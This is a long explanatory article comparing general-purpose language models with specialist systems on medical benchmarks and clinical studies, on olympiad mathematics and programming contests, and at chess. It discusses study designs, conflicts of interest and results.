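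### How a larger budget changes the result

With data, size or compute held equal, a generalist model tends to score a few points lower than a specialist if it is small for the amount it has to learn. The gap shrinks as models get larger, and generalists can score higher when data on each task is scarce. Specialists trained from scratch often do badly unless a small, well-tuned model can handle the task.

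When the best available generalist is compared with the best available specialist, the generalist can make up for its breadth by being larger. In the Apple experiment, a general model with 6.7 billion parameters beat 16 specialists with 1.3 billion each, although both sides used the same training compute. The general model was about five times the size of each specialist, so it took about five times as much compute to run. Frontier models are also larger than specialists and trained on more data, so they can win even where breadth would lower peak performance on a fixed budget.

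General models have larger budgets because customers in every field help to pay for them, while the developer of a specialist has to recover the cost from one field, as does the designer of a special-purpose chip. A specialist's developer can avoid most of that cost by starting from an openly available general model, as the makers of several of the medical models did. The specialist then has the generalist's training plus its own, and it stays ahead until a newer generalist improves on the old one by more than the extra training did.

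## Medical AI: general models against clinical tools

Researchers have compared medical language models with each new generation of general ones. Most of these tests compare the best available models of each kind, so they don't measure how much performance a model loses by being general when the budget is fixed.

### How GPT-4 overtook Med-PaLM 2

Early medical language models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT were trained on biomedical research, which worked clearly better for models that small than training on general text. Google then finetuned much larger general models for medicine. Med-PaLM started from a model with 540 billion parameters, and a panel of five clinicians prepared its extra training data. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, led on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

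In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, to beat Med-PaLM 2. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, left GPT-4's parameters unchanged and altered only the prompt, the text a model receives with each question.

Their method is called Medprompt. Before the test, GPT-4 writes a step-by-step explanation for each of a large set of practice questions. When an exam question arrives, a search program finds the practice questions closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt with their explanations and answers. A question about a runner's rib pain might come with worked examples about ribs or muscles. GPT-4 then answers the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is chosen. Shuffling helps because a model may favour whichever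 option comes first. When the order changes, that bias is spread across different answers, so the most common answer is more likely to reflect what the model knows.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 became the first model to score above 90% on MedQA, about nine points better than with a simple prompt. Its error rate was 27% lower than the best specialist model's. The method also needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, which used up to 44 per question. Nori and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset until the end to check that they had not overfitted the prompt to the test. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest. The method contains nothing specific to medicine, and they also applied it to exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering.

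GPT-4 still benefited from medical practice questions, but it read them while answering instead of learning from them in training. The result therefore shows that a strong general model with a good prompt could beat Med-PaLM 2, another general model with medical finetuning. Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini, soon took the lead. *Med42-v2* (2024) cites its score as 91.2%.

Tests of smaller medical models gave conflicting results. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on every reasoning dataset, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) tested medical versions of the newer Llama 3 on cases they were unlikely to have seen. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 66.4% on one set of cases, against 65% for the general model. The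 8-billion-parameter version scored 30% on another set, against 64.3% for the general model, so the medical training had apparently damaged skills the small model already had. Such damage isn't inevitable, because Med42-v2, also a finetuned Llama 3, improved on the original.

*BRIDGE* (2025) attributes the weakness of many medical models partly to the outdated models they were built on and partly to training data drawn mainly from research papers instead of patient records. *Medmarks* (2026) tested 61 models, including a medical model, Baichuan M3, and a general one, Qwen3, which each have 235 billion parameters. On questions with checkable answers, their win rates against other models were nearly equal, at 0.598 for Baichuan M3 and 0.603 for Qwen3. On open-ended questions, Baichuan M3 led by 0.568 to 0.516. But GPT-5.2, a general model, beat both of them on both kinds of question.

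### What "specialist" means for a clinical tool

Many doctors now use clinical tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. These tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a library and a language model bases its answer on them. According to Contrary Research, OpenEvidence draws on 35 million peer-reviewed publications and partners with leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

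Retrieval doesn't always help. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who runs an AI laboratory at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, warns in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) that retrieval tools can fetch the wrong references.

Oermann was the senior author of a study that compared these two tools with general models. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer pointed out that both tools are language models at their core and answer questions from every branch of medicine, which makes them generalists within medicine. Their makers haven't published which language models they use or how they trained them. The tools are specialists in that their libraries, instructions and layouts suit clinicians, but the underlying models may contain as much information about law or cooking as general models do. Comparing them with general models therefore tests whether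 adding medical references and engineering to a language model helps, and gives little evidence about whether narrow training would help.

### The NYU Langone study

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 500 MedQA questions and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well answers to health questions agree with physicians' judgement. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version in June 2026, with newer general models and 100 real queries. The table gives the published scores, most of them taken from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

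| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The most useful part of the study is its set of real queries, which clinicians at NYU Langone typed into the hospital system's private version of GPT during their work. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Even the AI summary at the top of a Google search scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools.

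Claude led OpenEvidence on MedQA by only three questions out of 500, and the systems didn't differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the researchers think its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined 1 to 3%. A doctor might reasonably prefer a tool that declines when it lacks good evidence, but completeness was one of the four qualities the physicians scored.

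### OpenEvidence on its own users' questions

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in the same month in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty and say which was better, or whether the two were about equal.

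The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. For example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 on accuracy and lost 14.7%, a difference of about 30 points. The other 40% were ties. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three when physicians saw only the text of the answers.

| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
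|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win, so many of its wins were slight. Length also mattered, because physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter one. But OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter. Familiarity with OpenEvidence had a smaller effect. OpenEvidence's lead was 33.8 points among physicians who had an account with it and 22.6 among those who didn't.

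OpenEvidence's strongest point was source quality, and its lead there grew to 59.3 points when physicians could see the citations. The general models could search the web, but OpenEvidence's agreements with journals may have given it better material. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the cited papers support OpenEvidence's answers.

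### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real queries from users of only one of the competing systems, and doctors may well ask the two kinds of system different things. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who took part in neither study, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Many of the OpenEvidence questions were lookups, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a lung mass. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions and tasks such as translation and summarising, at which a general model might have done better.

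But both studies also used HealthBench questions. On these, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model in the NYU study, while physicians in Feng's study preferred its answers by 14 to 28 points, depending on the measure. The source of the questions therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

The studies also scored answers differently. At NYU, graders scored each answer separately against fixed criteria, while Feng's physicians compared two answers side by side. NYU's four measures for the real queries included clarity, OpenEvidence's weak point, while Feng's five included source quality and verifiability, two of its strengths. The use of AI graders seems less likely to explain the different results. A panel of general models marked the HealthBench answers for the published NYU study, but when Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge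 the same pairs of answers as the physicians, the models also generally ranked OpenEvidence first. Their rankings differed from the physicians' mostly in the order of the rest.

OpenEvidence may also have improved between the studies. The NYU researchers collected its answers in September 2025 and February 2026, while Feng and colleagues used the version available in mid-June 2026. Both clinical tools have the same exam scores in the published NYU study as in the 2025 preprint, so the researchers appear to have kept the tools' old exam answers while replacing the general models with newer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It received the highest physician rating in the NYU study but lost to OpenEvidence in the study by Feng and colleagues.

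OpenEvidence's first complaint about the NYU study, as quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, was contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. Contamination is a serious concern for MedQA and HealthBench, because both are public, and OpenAI may have used its knowledge of HealthBench when developing later models. But it can't explain the result on NYU's real queries, which had never been public. OpenEvidence had a similar advantage in the other study. It receives over a million questions a day from physicians, so its developers could have tuned it to the kind of question Feng and colleagues used.

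Both studies also involve people with something to gain. OpenEvidence, which investors value at $12 billion, demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the NYU paper. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had published the paper after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the group stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. In the preprint, Oermann disclosed consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

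OpenEvidence helped plan Feng's data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. None of the researchers were affiliated with the company, and they fixed the analysis in advance and did it without knowing which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings, whereas the NYU researchers published only a sample of their real queries, which makes the NYU result harder to check.

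### Harm in requests for specialist advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, a third group (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm each system's advice could do if a doctor simply followed it. They chose 100 cases from written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient, and made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each of 4,249 possible actions by how much it would help or harm the patient. A system could do harm by recommending a bad action or by leaving out a necessary one.

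In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with precautions.

A 2026 update of the study tested 20 language models and four widely used clinical tools. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools were also less affected by the irrelevant details.

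A prompt that asked for complete recommendations raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores. Wu and colleagues think the tools already contain carefully written instructions like these. Some of the tools' advantage is therefore easy to copy. But the clinical tools as a group still did better than the four best general models under every prompt, so the instructions weren't their only advantage.

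Wu and colleagues' test is the best evidence for the clinical tools, because the usual biases would mostly have favoured the general models. The grading program ran on Gemini models, and three of the researchers consult for Google or its AI laboratory. About 70% of the cases were private, and no system did suspiciously better on the public ones. The test also casts some doubt on the NYU result, because the NYU researchers queried the clinical tools by hand and the general models through a direct software connection. Wherever Wu and colleagues could test a product both ways, it scored lower by hand, though the two tests took place on different dates, so updates may explain some of the difference.

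The advantage may be recent or unstable. A *Nature Medicine* reviewer described the clinical lead in an earlier version of NOHARM as very narrow. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, published in November 2026, found no overall winner among ten models. OpenEvidence scored highest on clinical reasoning, with 0.718 compared with an average of 0.543. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, scored highest on evidence-based decisions, with 0.459, but lowest on recommending what to do, with 0.082. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on recommendations, but it was only 0.246.

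Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those restricted to conventional resources, but still scored below the leading general models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had included all of its suggestions, they would have outscored it, because their own plans and the model's tended to omit different things.

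### Predictions from a hospital's own records

Oermann's group found a clear advantage for specialists on another kind of task. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, a family of small models pretrained partly on NYU Langone's patient records. The group tested how well the models predicted a patient's return to hospital within 30 days, death within 30 days, a long stay, the patient's other illnesses and an insurer's refusal to pay.

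The models were scored by AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who came back than to one who didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Without finetuning, both general and specialised models scored only 36.6% to 71.7% on four of the five tasks, but they did better at predicting death. After finetuning, the Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat finetuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%, and general models without finetuning up to 671 times its size by 1.66% to 23.66%.

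The result differs from the exam results because the necessary information is in private records. A general model can learn the material for a licensing exam from textbooks and papers on the web, but not what happened to hundreds of thousands of NYU Langone's patients after their doctors wrote each note. Notes also vary between hospitals and departments. *ClinicalBERT* (2019), an earlier model for predicting readmission, learned from intensive care records at one Boston hospital, and its developers advised other hospitals to train it on their own records. NYU Langone had taken a similar approach with NYUTron, which *Large Language Models in Drug Discovery and Development* (2024) describes as pretrained on clinical notes and finetuned for much the same predictions as Lang1.

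Lang1 was only partly specialized. Its pretraining data included 80 billion tokens from patient records and 627 billion from the internet, so almost nine tenths of it was general. Finetuning the model on several of the hospital tasks together also improved its performance on others. It worked well on records from another health system too, so what it had learned was not limited to one hospital.

Lang1 had pretrained on hospital records that were not available to the general models, so the comparison doesn't show that breadth made them worse at these predictions. A fairer test would pretrain a much larger general model on the same records. In biology, Intern-S1-Pro mostly beat a small specialist trained on the same data, and the same could happen here. For now, privacy rules keep most hospital records from developers of frontier models, and a hospital can use its own records to train a small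 model that predicts better than much larger ones.

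## Mathematics and programming contests

Studies of medical AI disagree partly because they mark answers differently. Contests in mathematics and programming are easier to mark, since the marker checks whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. They also set new problems every year, which reduces the risk that a model saw the problems in training. In both fields, developers first built systems specifically for the contests, and general reasoning models overtook those systems within about a year.

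### From o1-ioi to o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems worth 600 points in total. Each problem is split into subtasks with separate points, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI, compares three of the company's models on this contest and on CodeForces, a website that hosts live programming competitions. The first, o1, is a general model that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and adding a selection procedure designed for the olympiad. The third, o3, is a later general model without that procedure.

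For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote code that generated 256 random test inputs. A selection procedure ran the programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs, to avoid submitting several programs that behaved alike. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests. Starting with the hardest subtask, it submitted the best program from the best group. The researchers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.

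| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

At the olympiad, o1-ioi finished near the middle of the human field. When later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So it had written programs good enough for gold, but the procedure for choosing which programs to submit often missed them.

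With o3, the researchers sampled about 1,000 solutions to each whole problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often wrote a slow one that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs, such as random strings of up to four letters. This serves some of the same purpose as o1-ioi's grouping of outputs, but o3 learned to do it during training, without instructions from a programmer.

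The comparison doesn't hold training compute equal, because o3 had much more of it than o1. Specialisation helped within one generation of models, since o1-ioi was far better than o1, but the next general model, o3, improved on o1 by even more.

Hand-designed procedures still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used a similar combination of sampling, grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 olympiad (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems that year at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading university competition, where the best human team solved 11.

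### From AlphaProof to models that write ordinary proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth 7 points each, and contestants must prove their answers. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted it with two specialist systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to guide a program that applies geometric rules. AlphaProof handled the rest in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

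According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning on about 80 million problems. For hard contest problems, it trained further on variants of each problem. It solved three problems, including the hardest in the contest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved another. Together they scored 28 points, one point short of gold. Both systems needed the problems in formal language. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that some solutions took up to three days. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

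At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that his team had used no tools and had succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

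This comparison is weaker than the one between o1-ioi and o3, because the general models faced different problems a year later. Neither general model solved the hardest problem of 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* says they couldn't get its final answer, and describes two of the problems they did solve as straightforward. Specialists had also improved. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's system, which combined informal reasoning with proofs in Lean and also reached gold level, solving the same number of problems. General models had clearly surpassed the specialists of 2024 but had only matched the best specialist of 2025.

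Nor could just any general model do this. The best models tested in *MathArena* (2025) scored slightly less than 40% on the same problems.

### How general the winners of 2026 were

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, announced that their AI models had achieved perfect scores of 42 on the mathematics olympiad's problems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. Companies received the problems after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help and the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions.

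Xiaohongshu's winner was a general model with specialised additions. The company took a branch of a model that handles text, images, video and audio, and built a harness for the olympiad (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). A harness is a program that directs a model's work and gives it tools. This one had the model write proofs, test them and improve them repeatedly. Huawei said that its system, Celia, had "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several mathematical fields. That description does not show whether Celia can do anything besides mathematics.

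Better evidence for generalists comes from Anthropic, which gave the same six problems to its general model Claude Opus 5 without tools or a harness. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Two of the judges were other Claude models, but human experts also checked one solution per problem and gave each full marks.

Harnesses now make little difference to the strongest models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models in their makers' coding agents with the same models in the AutoFyn harness. The harness raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 points to 32.0, past the gold cutoff of 29. It added only 2.0 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and Claude Fable 5 completed the contest either way.

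The same general model can also do well in several olympiads. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which separate sessions of GPT-5.6 solve problems, review the solutions and verify them. The workflow reached the 2026 gold threshold in mathematics, physics, chemistry and informatics, with full marks in informatics and physics.

The mathematics olympiad has become too easy to rank the best systems. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics company Axiom Math, and InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that he awarded each of them 42 points. A specialist could still be better at harder mathematics, but this contest would not show it.

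### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers would see the move from o1-ioi to o3 as an example of the "bitter lesson" described by Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they add what they know about a problem, which helps at first. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, much more computation becomes available, and simpler methods based on search and learning overtake the handcrafted ones. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

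Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson but deny that it contradicts their case for specialists. They distinguish domain knowledge, which loses its value as computation grows, from domain specialisation. In their example, developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

Sutton's argument is about how to build a system, and it doesn't settle how many tasks one system should handle. One of his main examples, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, won through massive search on special hardware, but it was still a chess specialist.

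The CodeForces ratings roughly separate the effect of specialisation from that of domain knowledge. Specialisation, in the form of extra training on programming, raised o1's rating by 134 points. Domain knowledge, in the form of the hand-designed procedure, added another 407. So about three quarters of o1-ioi's advantage over o1 was of the kind that Sutton expects to be temporary, and o3 did better without the procedure. This supports Sutton, but Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that o3 would have done better still with extra training on programming alone.

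### Specialised training inside a general model

NVIDIA tested that kind of extra training in mathematics. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, and trained two copies further on mathematical proof, one on worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning. Each model then attempted 30 olympiad-level problems over up to eight rounds, checking its own proofs and revising the most promising. A jury of three general models from other companies marked the results out of 210.

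The researchers also tested each model as a checker on 300 proofs, accepting a proof only if the model approved it eight times out of eight.

| Model | Score after one round | Final score | False proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 34 | 162 | 32% | 23% |
| Trained on worked examples | 70 | 165 | 5% | 69% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 47 | 180 | 12% | 64% |

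The first-round scores count only proofs the model itself had accepted, while the final scores also count its best attempt at each remaining problem. The specialists found proofs they accepted much more quickly, but given eight rounds, the general model came within 2% of one specialist's score and 10% of the other's. As checkers, the specialists accepted fewer false proofs but also rejected far more correct ones. This strictness suits a search in which accepting a false proof ends work on the problem.

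So specialised training helped, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, though the specialists also had more training in total. NVIDIA used all three models together at the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 out of 42. Claude Opus 5 earned full marks without a harness, so a stronger general model can evidently make up for a lack of such specialisation.

But the general models may also have had a lot of specialised training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or comparing a numerical answer with the correct one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a specialist pipeline that rewards a model for code that passes when it runs. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the share of o3's reinforcement learning that was on programming. If the share was large, o3 may have overtaken o1-ioi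 partly because it was more specialised in programming than o1, even though it could also do much else.

This wouldn't make o3 less of a generalist, but it limits how far the result extends. A general model might improve much more slowly in fields where answers are hard to check, unless what it learns from mathematics and code carries over.

Reasoning skills seem to carry over from contests to ordinary software work, but the evidence is thin. In OpenAI's paper, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, without any procedure designed for the test. Both tasks are programming, so the result doesn't show that the skills carry over to other fields, and o3's larger training budget could explain much of the gain.

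A more direct test found neither benefit nor harm. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) finetuned six models on quantitative and logical problems that had nothing to do with time, then tested their reasoning about time. The training improved the skills it targeted, but accuracy on questions about time changed by an average of −0.06 percentage points, and no model gained more than 0.55 points or lost more than 1.23. The researchers lacked the resources to run the full experiments on larger models, which might behave differently.

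The gold-level results in physics and chemistry show that a model trained heavily on mathematics and code can also be strong in other sciences. They don't show that this training caused the strength, because GPT-5.6 could have been trained directly on physics and chemistry. The open version of Xiaohongshu's model had more uneven results. By the company's own figures, it scored 81.4 to Claude Opus 4.8's 72.1 on abstract visual puzzles, but 61 to 69.2 on a test of software work. The olympiad team used a different branch of the model, so we can't tell from these scores whether training for the contest made the model worse at other tasks.

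### What formal provers still add

A proof in ordinary language can look convincing and be wrong, and extra votes from model judges help little when the judges all miss the same error. During testing, NVIDIA's system accepted a proof that relied on an invalid step and gave an answer refuted by an explicit counterexample. The three NVIDIA models had approved it in all 24 of their judgments. At the olympiad, the system's checkers and a separate jury of models both overestimated the system's score by about two points because they gave credit for the same two flawed proofs.

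Lean would have rejected the invalid step. Such checking matters more in research than in contests, because research problems may have no answer key and few people qualified to mark the work. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says correctness on ten research-level problems is "hard to establish without expert review". *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several cases where formal systems have established correctness. Aristotle and Axiom Math's prover have each produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about how densely spheres can be packed in 8 and 24 dimensions.

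Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a mistranslated problem can still have a valid proof. The Lean pipeline in *Magenta* (2026) therefore ends with a judge that compares the formal proof with the original problem and the informal argument.

Even in formal mathematics, a general model can now do much of the proving, using a specialised tool called Lean. On its own, GPT-5.6 solved 112 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, a test of formal proof. In the workflow from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, it solved 251 and took first place. It also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics contest.

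## Chess engines and protein-structure predictors

General models overtook purpose-built systems in contest mathematics and programming within about a year, but they are still far behind in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess and protein folding to argue for specialists. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, isn't any good at chess by the standard of the best computers.

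### How a chess engine works

A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish, a free engine maintained by volunteers, uses a small neural network that returns a single number for each position. A score of +1 means an advantage worth roughly one pawn. The search assumes each player will choose their best move and passes scores back from the end of each sequence to the current position.

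Checking every reply to every move would take the chess engine Stockfish far too long, so it skips replies that can't change its choice. Suppose it has calculated that a knight move guarantees a score of at least 0.5. It then examines a queen move and finds that the first reply captures the queen, lowering the score to -8. The queen move is already worse than the knight move, so Stockfish skips the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta search, gives the same result as checking every reply to the same depth, in much less time.

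Stockfish's network has to be small because the engine runs it so often. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second, and even on old machines it is stronger than any human.

Stockfish's developers removed the last of its handwritten scoring rules in version 16.1. They trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored with a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' distinction between domain knowledge and specialisation, because people now put much less chess knowledge into Stockfish, but it still only plays chess.

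### General models at the board

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. A gap of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and 400 points means 91%. Stockfish 19 is rated up to 44 points above version 18, so it would score up to about 56% against the older version.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had general models play engines of varied strength and rated the results on the scale used by the chess website Lichess. The table compares the general models with Leela's network, which has 240 million parameters and here picks its moves without search. Leela's rating is quoted from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), and the expected scores are calculated from the ratings.

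| Player | Rating | Expected score against Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 | 50% |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 0.1% |

Each model played only 32 games, which leaves a margin of error of at least 120 points either way. An error of that size could change the order of Gemini and Sol, but both would still be far behind Leela. Stockfish is even further ahead. Lists based on games between engines rate recent versions above 3,600, though those ratings aren't directly comparable with Lichess's.

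The general models do much better on single positions than these ratings suggest. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini avoided mistakes in 89% of 1,000 positions from human games. But a player who errs on 11% of moves makes four or five mistakes in a 40-move game, and one is enough to lose to a strong opponent.

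General models have improved quickly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 of them, mostly against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and forfeited 72% by failing to follow instructions. The strongest model rated against an engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting, had a rating of 758 on the scale of another website, Chess.com. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap between this and Gemini's 2201, because *LLM CHESS* also found that results depended heavily on the format of the prompt.

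Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used 100 new positions to make sure no model had seen the answers. At publication in December 2025, the best frontier model found the right move in fewer than 40% of them. The two best of five human players scored 75% on a sample of 20 positions.

### Illegal moves and the cost of a move

A chess engine generates only legal moves. A language model writes a move as text, so it can propose one that breaks the rules or that no program can read. In *ChessArena* (2025), 51% of o3's answers in one mode of play were unreadable and only 1.6% were illegal, so its main problem was format. A small model trained on chess mainly had trouble with the rules, proposing illegal moves 31% of the time. That rate fell to 0.2% when the prompt listed the legal moves.

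Later models made fewer of these errors, though not uniformly. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports badly formed moves in 0.07% of GPT-5's answers at a moderate reasoning setting and in 14.4% of Claude Opus's. These figures exclude well-formed moves that break the rules.

General models also use far more computation. A network needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Leela's network treats the 64 squares as tokens and uses about 31 billion operations to choose a move. A general model that runs 100 billion parameters per token and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it moves would use 2 quadrillion operations, about 65,000 times as many. At $10 per million tokens, each move would cost 10 cents.

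### A language model with an engine inside

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a chess-playing language model called Queen. They joined SmolLM3, a general model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training, to Leela's network. Extra layers let the language model read the network's internal numbers as it writes. They first trained Queen on questions about where the pieces stand, then on questions about which moves are possible and what the board would look like several moves later.

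After it was first trained to explain moves, Queen had a rating of 1782. A version that received the board as text instead of through Leela's network, but was otherwise trained the same way, lost all 32 of its games. The researchers gave it a rating of 514, the same as two other models that lost every game. The difference was therefore 1,268 points, or more if 514 is too high. Novaknown concludes that the engine adds 2,183 points, but it subtracts 514 from Queen's final rating, which comes from a later stage of training.

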